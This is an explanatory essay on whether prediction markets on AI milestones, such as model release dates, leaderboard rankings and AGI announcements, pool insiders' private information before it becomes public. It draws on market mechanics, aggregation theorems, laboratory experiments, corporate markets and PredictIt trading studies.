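# Do Prediction Markets on AI Milestones Reveal Private Information Early?

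## How these markets work and what "aggregating information" means

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The best-known markets cover elections and sport. Traders can now also buy contracts on whether an AI company will release a model by a certain date, whose model will lead a ranking, or whether anyone will settle a famous conjecture. Supporters care mostly about the price, which is public and, they argue, sums up what the traders know.

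A few people often know in advance whether or when an AI milestone will happen. In December 2025, OpenAI staff were in a position to know the planned release date of the company's next language model before the public did, while contracts on that date were trading on Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of accounts bet over the course of a week on a release by 13 December. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. That does not prove an employee was behind them, since luck or a close reading of public hints could have produced the same result. But if somebody did know the date, could an outsider who watched only the price have learned it too, and how many days ahead?

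There are three competing views of how markets aggregate information. In the first, prices pool the scattered knowledge of many traders well before the outcome is public. In the second, people who trade without relevant knowledge keep traders from agreeing until the end. In the third, a small informed group can set a good price while everyone else continues to disagree.

### From a bet to a probability

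The usual contract comes in two halves. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens, and a No share pays $1 if it does not. Suppose a trader thinks the event has probability *p*, and a Yes share costs *q* dollars. The trader gains 1 − *q* with probability *p* and loses *q* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected profit is

*p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*.

A trader who cares only about expected profit buys Yes when their probability *p* is above the price *q* and sells when it is below. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the price ends up somewhere among the traders' beliefs, with more weight on those who stake more. This is why people often read a price of 0.37 as a 37% probability.

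Market prices only approximate traders' beliefs about probability, because fees, dislike of risk and the wait for payment also affect them. The section heading "Prices Are Probabilities" in Polymarket's guide, *Prices & Orderbook*, is therefore a little strong. For example, someone certain that an event will happen by 2035 can buy a Yes share at $0.95 and earn five cents over about nine years, but a savings account may well earn more unless the platform pays interest. Prices on distant milestones thus reflect beliefs less accurately than prices on next month's model release.

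Polymarket and its American rival Kalshi match traders through a limit-order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A limit order adds an offer to the book at a price the trader chooses, while a market order trades at once at the best price available. The highest standing offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. In Polymarket's example, the bid is 0.34 and the ask is 0.40, so the site displays the midpoint, 0.37, even though a market order would buy at 0.40 or sell at 0.34. When the spread is wider than 0.10, the site shows the last traded price instead, and in a quiet market that trade may be days old.

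A new market starts with no shares. If one person offers $0.60 for a Yes share and another offers $0.40 for a No share, the exchange takes the combined $1 and creates a share for each buyer. Exactly one of the two shares will pay $1, so the exchange already holds what it will owe. A bid for Yes at price X is also an offer to sell No at $1 − X, which is why Kalshi's data feed lists only bids, according to its *Orderbook Responses*. A Kalshi trader sells a Yes share by buying a No share, and the exchange swaps the pair for $1.

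Kalshi's *Order types* gives an example that also shows how knowledge gets into a price. Traders are offering 500 Yes shares at 10 cents and more at 12 cents. A market order for 1,000 shares takes 500 at each price, for an average of 11 cents, and leaves the cheapest Yes share at 12 cents. If the buyer was an engineer who knew the release date, the two-cent rise reflects some of that knowledge. What happens next depends on the other traders. They may assume the buyer was a fan acting on a whim and offer more shares at 10 cents, or they may suspect that the buyer knows something and raise their prices.

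They are guessing which kind of trader they are dealing with. An informed trader acts on private information (knowledge relevant to the outcome that some traders have and the public does not) or on a better analysis of public facts. An insider is an informed trader whose knowledge comes from a position of trust, such as a job at an AI company. A noise trader's orders carry no information about the outcome. The person may be trading because they like the company, enjoy gambling or have misread the rules.

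These traders all pay the spread, so some information is not worth trading on. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) measured quotes in 600 Polymarket markets. The median spread was about 4% of the price for contracts between 0.40 and 0.60, but 13% to 18% for contracts below 0.10. If a contract on an unlikely milestone has a bid of 0.046 and an ask of 0.054, someone with good reason to put the chance at 0.052 cannot expect to profit from a market order, and that small piece of information may never reach the price.

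### Real money and play money

Kalshi takes dollars and operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Polymarket settles in USDC, a digital token that tracks the dollar. PredictIt, an older American site for political contracts, also uses real money and an order book. Much of the argument that noise traders keep beliefs from converging rests on a study of PredictIt's traders.

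Manifold, by contrast, uses play money called mana. New users get 1,000 mana for free and can never turn it into cash. Manifold first matches each trade against any limit orders, then sends it to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by formula after each trade. Anyone may open a market on any question, and the person who opened it normally resolves it, which means officially deciding whether the contract pays out.

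These differences have opposite effects on how readily private information reaches the price. An engineer with a secret could make thousands of dollars on Polymarket but would gain only prestige on Manifold. However, Polymarket's order book needs someone to take the other side of a trade, while Manifold's market maker will trade with a lone informed user at any time and move its price accordingly.

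### Four properties that people run together

Aggregating information is different from three other things a market might do well, though people often use the term loosely to praise any price that looks sensible.

Consensus means that traders' beliefs about the outcome have converged. Ten traders who read the same confident rumour about a launch might all settle on a probability of 0.80, but their consensus is worthless if the one engineer who knows that the company has postponed the launch never trades.

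Information aggregation is the pooling of many traders' separate knowledge into one price. Suppose a launch next week requires the model to pass its safety tests and the company to have enough servers. The public gives each condition an independent 50% chance, so the launch has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Alice knows that the model passed, and Bob knows that the servers are ready. Each alone would put the launch at 0.50, but the two facts together make it certain. A price of 0.50 therefore matches what each of them believes but is far below what their combined knowledge implies. Bob can correct the price if he notices that it has risen from 0.25 to 0.50 without any news, infers that somebody must know about the tests, and buys more. Much of the dispute is about whether real traders manage to make that kind of inference.

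Aggregation also does not require consensus. If Alice and Bob have enough money to buy every Yes share on offer below 0.98, the price will rise to 0.98, even if a hundred sceptics who have spent their budgets on No shares still think the chance is 0.30.

A market is calibrated when its prices match how often events happen, so that about 70% of contracts priced at 0.70 pay out. If 20 of 100 contracts will pay, a market that prices all of them at 0.20 is perfectly calibrated, but its readers learn only the base rate (how often such events happen in general). A second market prices the 20 that will pay at 0.90 and the other 80 at 0.05. It is less well calibrated, because all of its 0.90 contracts pay and none of its 0.05 contracts do, but any reader would prefer it. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the price and the outcome (1 or 0), reflects the second market's advantage.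 Lower is better, and the first market scores 0.16 while the second scores 0.004. Manifold offers its calibration record as proof that the site works, but that record doesn't show how much its traders know that others do not.

Lead time is the time between a price's move towards the outcome and the first public report. Suppose Alice and Bob wait until an hour before the press release, then push the price from 0.25 to 0.99. The market has aggregated everything they know, but outsiders gain only an hour. If the price instead drifts from 0.25 to 0.40 three weeks ahead and stays there, the lead time is three weeks, but anyone who reads 0.40 as a probability will still expect no launch.

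An outsider can learn a secret early from a prediction market only if the market aggregates traders' information and does so before the secret becomes public. Traders do not need to reach a consensus, and a well-calibrated market may still fail to meet either condition.

### What AI contracts pay on

Traders in AI markets bet on whether a contract's written resolution criteria will be met, so private information is worth money only to the extent that it helps predict how the contract will resolve.

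Contracts on whether a model will be released by a given date involve the clearest kind of secret, because company staff may already know the date, as may invited testers, business partners and journalists briefed in advance. Even they can't be certain, since companies move launches at the last minute. The contracts also differ in what counts as a release. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE*, the template for contracts on whether a named organisation will release a named model before a stated date, excludes a closed beta (a trial for invited users) but counts a release to only some paying members. In Polymarket's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model on December 16*, an open beta or an open waiting list was enough if OpenAI described the model as one of its most capable or as a next-generation flagship. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, put the bets on one new OpenAI model at nearly $10 million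 and described companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

Most leaderboard contracts are settled using Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote between them. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays on the company that is first in the site's text ranking at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2026. If companies tie in rank, the one with the higher underlying score wins. If their scores are also equal, the first in alphabetical order wins, which would put Google ahead of xAI. Kalshi's *TOPAI* requires an organisation to hold first place alone on any one day before the deadline. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* uses the coding scores from another ranking, LiveBench, and splits the $1 payout between tied companies.

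No single insider knows enough to predict the outcome here. A Google engineer may know how strong Google's next model is but not what OpenAI will release that month. The people who run the leaderboard see votes before the public table changes, but they can't see unreleased models that nobody has submitted. As in the Alice-and-Bob problem, the relevant information is split among different people, so a market has more to aggregate here than when it predicts a release date.

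Other contracts pay when a model reaches a set score. The CFTC register *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025) lists a Kalshi contract on whether any AI model will score above a given level on ARC-AGI-2, a visual puzzle test, before a given date. Kalshi's *AISPIKE* similarly pays if a model reaches at least a stated Chatbot Arena score before the deadline, with a check at 10 a.m. Eastern time each day. A lab can run many public tests in-house weeks before it publishes anything, so its researchers may know the score early, and so may the benchmark maintainers who verify results. But they may not know whether the result will appear before the deadline.

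The rules differ most for mathematical problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which mathematicians had solved until 2026. A Kalshi contract, which the crypto wallet Solflare also lists as *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, pays only if the institute officially announces an award. Peer-reviewed publication alone is not enough, and the terms bar anyone with material non-public information from trading. Polymarket's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025* required an announcement that someone had solved a problem, but not a prize. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires an AI system to be the principal solver and a reputable journal to publish the proof, but does not require the institute's recognition.

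The difference mattered in practice in September 2026, when an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American reported it as the second Millennium problem ever solved. A holder of the Kalshi contract still had to wait for an award, which only the Clay Mathematics Institute can make under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018). Many people also had early knowledge. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI began its own attempt on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the problems. It later realised that the rumours concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Researchers, lab staff and people who overheard them could all have traded on what they knew.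 Rumours also make lead time harder to measure, because a price that moves after they reach a public forum is no longer ahead of the public.

Contracts that look identical can pay differently across platforms. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes a case in which the rapper Cardi B appeared on stage among other entertainers without audibly singing. Polymarket counted this as a performance and paid Yes. Kalshi found its own rules ambiguous, froze trading and settled at the last traded price. An insider who knew every detail of the show in advance could have won on one platform and not on the other.

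The event and the payout rule differ most in contracts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, another Kalshi contract, pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only source used to verify this. Kalshi lists the contract for several deadlines at once, which is called a deadline ladder. Polymarket's contract on an announcement by the end of 2026 also accepts a consensus of credible reporting, according to the rule reprinted by the market tracker Orrery. In both cases, the valuable private information is what OpenAI's leadership intends to say. Someone who drafts the company's press releases may know more about that than a researcher who has tested its best unreleased model.

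## The case that prices pool private information before the outcome

Optimists about prediction markets usually start from *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a 1945 essay against central planning by the economist Friedrich Hayek. It argues that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who each know a little, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty, and that a planner could never collect it in time. Prices convey some of this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though few of them know why the price rose.

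Staff at an AI company hold scattered knowledge of the same sort. A tin buyer only has to react to a price, but a forecaster wants it to equal the probability that someone with all the scattered facts would give. Hayek did not show that prices do this. The argument that they can comes from later work on what people learn from each other's behaviour.

### Why rational traders should not go on disagreeing

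Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if each person has different private information. A common prior means that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if neither had any private information. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the result as the claim that people "cannot agree to disagree".

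To prove this, let *M* be the smallest set of possible situations that Alice and Bob commonly know to contain the true one. Alice's information divides *M* into groups of situations that she can't tell apart. Her probability for the event is commonly known to be *a*, so it is *a* in every group, and therefore *a* across *M* as a whole. Bob's information divides *M* differently, but the same reasoning gives *b* across *M* as a whole. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability given *M*, so *a* = *b*.

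In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied similar reasoning to trade. They assumed that traders share a prior, that they have no reason to trade except private information, and that everyone knows all this. If an engineer then offers $0.40 for a Yes share that was priced at $0.25, her only possible reason is that she knows something, so potential sellers should refuse and raise their own estimates. Her offer reveals her information before she can profit from it. Economists call this result the no-trade theorem.

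The theorem supports the optimists in one respect, since willingness to trade itself reveals information. But it also implies that if everyone reasoned like this, nobody would ever trade, and the engineer would have no reason to make her offer or to find anything out. A working market needs someone informed traders can expect to win money from, either people who trade for other reasons or a sponsor willing to take a loss.

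### Three insiders and four possible weeks

Suppose a sponsor runs an automated market maker for a contract that pays $1 if a company releases a model in week 4. The release will come in one of four weeks, which the public considers equally likely. Carol, Dev and Erin work in different departments. Carol knows whether the release is in week 1, Dev whether it is in week 2, and Erin whether it is in week 3. Everyone knows who can check which week. The release is in fact in week 4, so each of them can rule out only one week.

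The price starts at 0.25. Carol rules out week 1, which leaves three weeks, and buys until the price is 1/3. If the release had been in week 1, she would have sold until the price was zero, so Dev can infer from the rise that week 1 is out. He also knows that week 2 is out, so he buys until the price is 1/2. Erin infers from the two rises that weeks 1 and 2 are out, rules out week 3 herself, and buys until the price is 1. Anybody watching now knows the release week, although none of the three knew it when trading began.

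The pooling fails if Dev and Erin don't learn from the price. Dev's own information rules out one of the four weeks, which gives a probability of 1/3. The price is already 1/3, so Dev doesn't trade, and neither does Erin. All three agree on a price that reflects only Carol's information.

Traders may also have an incentive to delay or hide what they know. Suppose the market maker pays each trader for reducing the squared error, so that a trader who moves the price from *q* to *r* receives (*x* − *q*)² − (*x* − *r*)², where *x* is the eventual payout of 1 or 0. Carol earns about 12 cents, Dev 19 and Erin 25. The sponsor loses 56 cents in total, the most it could lose from a starting price of 0.25. But Carol would have earned Erin's 25 cents if she had let the other two trade first. She might therefore wait, or even push the price the wrong way to mislead them.

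### What holds when traders are strategic

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that prices can still pool traders' information despite this kind of strategic trading. The theorem assumes a fixed number of traders who share a prior, care only about expected profit and take account of their own effect on the price. For a broad class of contracts, in every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no trader can gain by deviating alone), the price converges to the value implied by the traders' pooled information as trading approaches its close.

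The result depends on having a market maker with whom an informed trader can always trade. In one version of the model, traders take turns revising the price set by an automated market maker, which pays them for improving it, as in Carol's case. The economist Robin Hanson devised this mechanism. In the other version, which builds on Albert Kyle's model of insider trading, noise traders submit random orders alongside the informed traders. Competing market makers see only the total of these orders, then set the price at their best estimate of the payout.

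The contract must also be "separable". A contract is not separable if, for some prior, every trader expects the same payout *v* whatever their private information, even though the true payout may differ from *v*. The price can then get stuck at *v* because no trader expects to profit from moving it.

Ostrovsky gives a four-state example that is easy to adapt to AI releases. Two labs will each launch a model in either week 1 or week 2, with all four combinations equally likely. A contract pays $1 if they launch in the same week. An insider at each lab knows that lab's launch week but thinks the other lab is equally likely to choose either week, so both insiders value the contract at $0.50. Together they know what it will pay. Yet neither has a reason to trade at $0.50, and neither learns anything from the other's inaction. The insiders agree on the contract's value, consistent with Aumann's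 theorem, but that value doesn't help anyone forecast whether the labs will launch in the same week.

Many ordinary contracts are separable. These include any contract that pays in exactly one of the states that the traders' pooled information can distinguish, such as the week-4 contract. They also include contracts whose payout rises with a sum of the traders' signals. For example, a contract on whether Google's model will outscore OpenAI's qualifies if one trader knows Google's score and another knows OpenAI's, because its payout depends only on the gap between the scores and never falls as Google's lead grows.

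The proof uses an imaginary outsider who sees every price and understands the traders' strategies. If she is rational, her probabilities can't drift in a direction she could predict, and a theorem guarantees that such probabilities eventually settle. If the contract is separable and they settled while she still thought two different payouts were possible, at least one trader could expect to profit by moving the price, and that opportunity would not vanish as the close approached. A profit-seeking trader would eventually take it. The outsider must therefore end up certain of the payout, and the price must match it. Carol can delay or bluff, but she can't gain by keeping her secret until the market closes.

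This result is strong, but it describes only the final price and does not guarantee a useful price three weeks earlier. Ostrovsky notes that it extends to markets that end at a random time, as a market on a surprise launch would, but the announcement could then come before the price has converged. Informed traders must also be able to trade on a scale comparable to the noise, or their orders will barely affect the price.

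The theorem does not cover a pure limit-order book, which Polymarket and Kalshi use to match trades. Trading firms may choose to post offers there, but the mechanism does not guarantee that anyone will, or that the offers will reflect what earlier trades revealed. *The Informational Content of the Limit Order Book* (Groeger 2016), an empirical study of PredictIt, makes this objection. Manifold's automated market maker is closer to the theorem's assumptions, although its traders bet only play money.

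*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) shows that the result is fragile even with a market maker. A small change in what traders know can make a separable contract non-separable, and whoever writes a contract rarely knows what its future traders will know. The paper's remedy is to let traders buy more information. As the cost of that information falls, nearly all contracts come to aggregate information. In the two-lab example, an insider who could cheaply buy a hint about the other lab's date would have a reason to trade.

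Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) considered traders who have only vague probabilities and dislike betting on unknown odds. With such traders, separable contracts may fail to aggregate information, and the market maker's starting price can influence the final price. They found both effects in laboratory prediction markets. Vague probabilities seem especially likely for events with few precedents, such as an AI proof of a famous conjecture.

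### What happened in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, researchers give traders their private information, so they can compare the market price with what it would be if traders had pooled everything. They can rarely do this in a real market because they don't know what private information traders had. The experiments also test conditions that the theorem leaves out, because they use double auctions, in which participants trade with each other without a market maker.

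Plott and Sunder's experiment in *Efficiency of Experimental Security Markets with Insider Information* (1982) studied an easier problem than aggregation. They told some traders the true state outright and did not tell the others who these insiders were. After a few repetitions, prices moved almost immediately to near the level that the insiders' knowledge implied, and insiders earned hardly more than anyone else. In *Price-Conveyed Information vs. Observed Insider Behavior*, Banks repeated one of these markets with different insiders each period, so that the others could not learn whom to watch. Prices followed the same pattern, but the evidence that uninformed traders were learning from the price was less conclusive.

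In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, Plott and Sunder (1988) set up three possible states and gave each trader only part of the information needed to identify the true state. If it was X, half the traders learned that it was not Y and the other half learned that it was not Z, so their combined information was enough to identify X.

Under one set of payoffs, traders have to infer a security's value from the absence of higher bids. The security is equally likely to pay 50, 240 or 490 francs, the experiment's currency, and its true value is 50. Traders who know that it is not 240 value it at 270, the average of 50 and 490, while those who know that it is not 490 value it at 145. If they all rely only on their own clues, the price should settle near 270. But a trader who knew that the value was not 50 would pay up to 365. If nobody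 is bidding between 270 and 365, nobody can have that clue, and the value must be 50.

Plott and Sunder tested three market designs. Prices came close to the pooled-information prediction when a single security paid everyone the same amount, and also when payoffs differed between traders but each state had its own security. Aggregation was minimal when a single security paid different amounts to different traders. In that design, traders could not tell whether a high bid came from someone with good news or someone with a generous payoff.

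For three decades, economists treated the two successes as a foundation for prediction markets. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues then tried to reproduce them with 144 students and four times as much data in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (2019). They registered the experiment in advance and followed the original procedures closely, but the attempt largely failed. In one market, a security should have traded at 230 francs whenever the state was X. In the three rounds with state X, its price averaged 170, 215 and 215 francs in the original experiment, but 88, 107 and 98 in the replication. Even if traders had ignored each other completely, the price should have been 146.

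The same team then tested a design that the original experiment had not included. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2022), each state had its own security, which paid the same amount to every holder. These markets aggregated information robustly. The result supports the optimists' case because many prediction markets have that structure. A contract on which company will lead a ranking has one share for each company, and every holder of a winning share gets the same dollar. A deadline ladder can work similarly. Someone who thinks a launch will come in March can buy Yes on "by the end of March" and No on "by the end of February", and will earn an extra dollar only if the launch comes in March.

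Even so, prices often pool only part of traders' private information. In *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices*, Page and Siemroth (2021) used many market experiments to estimate that prices reflected almost all public information but less than 50% of private information. Shachat and Srinivasan (2022), in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, produced a much worse case, in which prices were steady but had no correlation with true values. A steady price therefore doesn't show that traders have worked out the answer.

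It is hard to say whether a real AI market should do better or worse than these experiments. Real traders have more money at stake, more time and more practice. But the students in the Plott and Sunder experiments knew what kinds of clues existed and that half of them held each one. A Polymarket trader usually doesn't know whether any insider is trading, which makes a price rise much harder to interpret.

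### When staff trade on their own company's plans

The nearest precedent for AI staff trading on their employer's milestones is the internal prediction markets that companies have run on their own deadlines and sales. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied those at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a basic materials producer labeled "Firm X" in the version published in 2015. Google's markets were the most relevant. Between 2005 and 2007, 1,465 employees made more than 70,000 trades, many of them on whether the company would meet quarterly goals such as finishing a product on time. They traded play money through an order book, while Ford and Koch used automated market makers. Google employees' winnings bought tickets in a raffle with prizes of $10,000 a quarter.

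The markets had a lower mean squared error than the available expert forecasts at all three companies. For yes-or-no events, this measure is the same as the Brier score.

| Company | What the market forecast | Source of the expert forecast | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly vehicle sales | Ford's official forecaster | 26% |
| Google | Demand for its products | Ranges that an expert drew up for the contracts | 27% |
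| Koch | Economic indicators and prices | Ranges or thresholds set for the contracts | 8% to 9% |

Ford's result is the most impressive comparison, because the company relies on its official forecasts to plan production. But it covers only six vehicle lines over 13 weeks, and the gap could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.104). The experts at Google and Koch were only helping to set up contracts and may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecasters. Google's result is still relevant to Polymarket and Kalshi, because it shows an order book without an automated market maker can produce useful forecasts.

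Google's employees were much too optimistic about deadlines. Estimates by Cowgill and Zitzewitz imply that a contract on a project finishing on time was worth only about $0.25 when it traded at $0.50. Prices of optimistic contracts also rose after days when Google's shares had gone up, then soon fell back. More experienced traders profited by betting against the optimism, and by the end of the period the bias had essentially disappeared.

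Team members and their friends made about 10% of trades, but they did not correct the mispricing. They tended to bet on success and made no systematic profit. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters, who knew the company well but had less stake in any one project, were less optimistic and made more money. Some team members may have been overconfident, while others may have wanted their project to look good, since Google displayed the prices on its internal home page. This bias is probably weaker on Polymarket, where an anonymous employee can make thousands of dollars and has no reason to trade to impress a manager. Still, people who work on a model aren't necessarily good at predicting when it will ship.

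Staff sometimes knew things that their company's leaders had failed to act on. One Google executive admitted at a company meeting that they had missed the same hiring goal for six quarters in a row, and that employees had bet heavily against it. The company changed its plans and met the goal the next quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble for a project.

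Information also seems to have spread through conversation. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found strong correlations between the trades of Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other. Ten colleagues buying the same contract may therefore be acting on one piece of information, and a trader who counts them as ten independent sources will push the price too far.

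Google's record is weaker evidence about closely held secrets. The company ran no markets on projects it had to keep confidential within small teams, or on figures, such as advertising revenue, that could have moved its share price. It would probably have barred markets on an unreleased frontier model for the same reasons. And because every trader worked at Google, these markets can't show how well prices would reflect a few employees' knowledge if most traders were outsiders.

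### What the argument takes for granted

The optimists' argument depends on traders sharing a prior. Yu and colleagues explain that in models where traders share a prior and differ only in their information, the price converges to a shared, updated belief. Other models assume that traders have the same information but different priors. The price is then a kind of average of their opinions. Under one standard assumption about attitudes to risk, the average is weighted by wealth, so if traders with a total of $900 put the chance at 0.20 and traders with a total of $100 put it at 0.90, the price will be 0.27. That price might be a good forecast, but it pools no private information, because the traders all have the same information.

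A common prior is a reasonable approximation for a model release next week, since traders can all look up how often the company has released a model after similar hints. It is much less plausible for AGI, because people who have read the same research disagree by decades about when it will arrive. An outsider may therefore learn more from the price of an AGI contract about which camp has the most money than about anything happening inside a lab.

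Traders must also learn from prices, as Dev and Erin had to. The experiments suggest that people do this imperfectly, even when the experimenter has told them what other traders might know.

Finally, someone must always be ready to trade. Manifold's market maker always is, but anyone who posts an offer on Polymarket or Kalshi risks selling to someone who already knows the outcome. They can expect to cover those losses only if enough uninformed traders also accept their offers at prices that favour the seller. The case for pooling information through an order book therefore depends on uninformed traders, whose losses fund the informed traders' profits, even though their trades also make the price harder to read.

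## The case that noise traders keep beliefs apart

Noise traders make a price harder to read. Groeger, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2016 that they can also stop informed traders from learning from each other, so that people still disagree when a market closes. The main evidence comes from 4,452 PredictIt traders who bet on that year's Republican caucus in Iowa, the first contest in the race for the party's presidential nomination.

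Groeger looks for consensus among traders rather than judging whether the price was right. An election happens only once, so if a candidate priced at 0.40 wins, nobody can tell whether 0.40 was a poor forecast or a good one followed by an unlikely result. Following Aumann, Groeger reasons that rational traders who watch the same market should learn from each other until they agree, so lasting disagreement suggests that private information isn't spreading. Even if this inference is right, the price could still be good, as it was when Alice and Bob outbid a hundred sceptics.

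### How uninformed sellers could hold a price down

Groeger imagines a market in which all the informed traders think an event will happen. The only people betting against it are noise traders, who offer Yes shares at random prices below $0.25. Informed traders buy them, so every trade takes place below $0.25. A newcomer who sees only those prices would wrongly conclude that informed traders think the event is unlikely. Newcomers who suspect this will ignore the price and rely on what they already know, and if everyone does that, nobody learns anything from the market.

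The example works only if informed buyers don't compete with each other. Suppose they all put the chance at 0.90. Each expects to make at least 65 cents on a share that costs 25 cents or less, so anyone who can't find enough shares has good reason to outbid the others by offering 26 cents. Somebody else then bids 27, and raising the bid remains worthwhile until it is close to 90. A noise trader who would have accepted 10 cents then receives the best bid, almost 90, and the trade price roughly matches the informed buyers' estimate.

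Competition raises the price unless the informed traders run out of money before the noise traders run out of shares to sell. At a price of 0.25, noise traders must put up 75 cents for every 25 cents from informed traders, or three dollars for each dollar. If noise traders spread their offers evenly between zero and 0.25, the average price is 0.125 and they need seven dollars for each dollar.

Noise traders must therefore bet mostly on one side and outspend informed traders several times over. This could happen when fans rush to back a favourite. It is also more likely on an exchange that limits each person's stake, because a few well-informed people can't buy everything on offer. If 100 informed traders can each stake at most $850, noise traders can hold the price at 0.25 with $255,000.

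### PredictIt's limits and fees

PredictIt had that limit. The CFTC (2014) let Victoria University of Wellington run the site as a small academic project without registering it as an exchange. A trader could invest at most $850 in a contract, and each contract could have at most 5,000 traders. The university set the $850 limit by taking the $500 limit of an older academic market, the Iowa Electronic Markets, and adjusting it for inflation. In July 2025, the CFTC raised the investment limit to $3,500 and removed the limit on the number of traders, after hearing that contracts that had reached the trader limit could become too illiquid to trade at market prices.

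Fees discouraged informed trading further. *Understanding market functionality and trading success* (Schmitz and Rothschild, 2019) reports that PredictIt took 10% of the profit on each winning position and 5% of all money that a trader withdrew. Someone who deposits money to buy a share at $0.60 and wins gets back $0.96 after the first fee and about $0.91 after the second, so they need to put the chance of winning at about 66% to expect to break even. Because PredictIt also blocked automated trading, professional firms that might have corrected the price had little reason to take part.

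Schmitz and Rothschild used PredictIt's records of the same caucus and the same number of traders. Their study is the closest thing to a replication of Groeger's, although they were mainly interested in which traders made money. Groeger reports rebuilding the complete order book, including offers that nobody accepted. Schmitz and Rothschild could not, because each night PredictIt deleted orders that traders could no longer afford or that would have put them over the $850 limit, and for much of the period it kept no record of these deletions. If Groeger's data had the same gap, the rebuilt book would contain offers that no longer existed, but the executed trades would not be affected.

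### What the Iowa traders did

The market had 14 candidates, each with a Yes and a No share. Donald Trump, Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio were the favourites. Cruz, the eventual winner, led the market at first, but Trump later overtook him and stayed ahead until a few hours before it closed.

Groeger expected trading to dwindle as beliefs converged, since people who agree have less reason to trade with each other, but it surged. In Schmitz and Rothschild's data, 13% of all the shares changed hands on 1 February 2016 and another 26% on 2 February, the final day. But Iowa Republicans voted on the evening of 1 February, so much of the last surge probably happened while officials were counting votes and Trump was losing his lead. Such news can cause heavy trading even among people who agreed an hour earlier, because some react faster than others or interpret the early counts differently.

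Prices can also be accurate when trading surges late. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied Kalshi's election contracts from their launch on 4 October 2024 to election day. The last five days accounted for 63% of the money traded. Yet over that month, Kalshi's prices on the presidential race were more accurate than the forecasts of three leading poll-based models.

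Groeger also looked for consensus in the unfilled orders. If informed traders had all come to favour Cruz, their offers to buy his Yes shares should have piled up while they waited for noise traders to sell. Groeger found no clear build-up on either side of the book for any of the three favourites. The missing deletions matter most here, because defunct offers on both sides could hide a build-up.

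This test also treats agreement on a probability as the same thing as agreement on a winner. If every trader put Cruz's chance at 0.45, some might offer to buy at 0.43 and others to sell at 0.47. The order book would look balanced even though they all agreed.

The evidence on portfolios is more persuasive. Groeger tracked which of the 28 shares each trader held and which they bought next. Most traders bought more of what they already had, both 20 days and 10 days before the end, and many were still betting against Cruz late in the market. Likewise, the 30 traders who profited most from their predictions started with positions that favoured Cruz and added to them when they could. Unfilled orders, which show what traders wanted but had not managed to buy, did not shift systematically towards one candidate either.

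Later work supports the view that traders rarely change sides. Schmitz and Rothschild found that 72% of traders in the Republican market held positions until it closed, and only about 15% closed a position and then opened another in the same contract. Crane and Strumpf found that in PredictIt's market on the 2016 presidential election, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump's side, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. Some traders were probably backing the candidate they liked, regardless of changes in the price.

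Still, people can learn from a price without acting on it. The average trader in the Republican market risked only $122, so trading again after a small change of mind was hardly worth the effort. Traders who sold at a profit to switch candidates also paid 10% of the gain. Traders could not all have moved to the same side, because somebody has to hold the No share that matches each Yes share.

Groeger next compared the profits of people who joined at different times. Late entrants could study a longer history of prices and offers, so they should have earned systematically different profits if they learned anything from it. Groeger found no statistically significant difference. It isn't clear how early the earliest group joined. The text gives entry times from about six months to 20 days before the end, but the chart's legend gives dates between 20 January and 2 February 2016, all within the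 last two weeks.

Equal profits can't show whether traders learned from the market's history, because they also fit the optimists' account. If the price already reflected everything useful in that history, latecomers would have paid a fair price and gained nothing extra from studying it.

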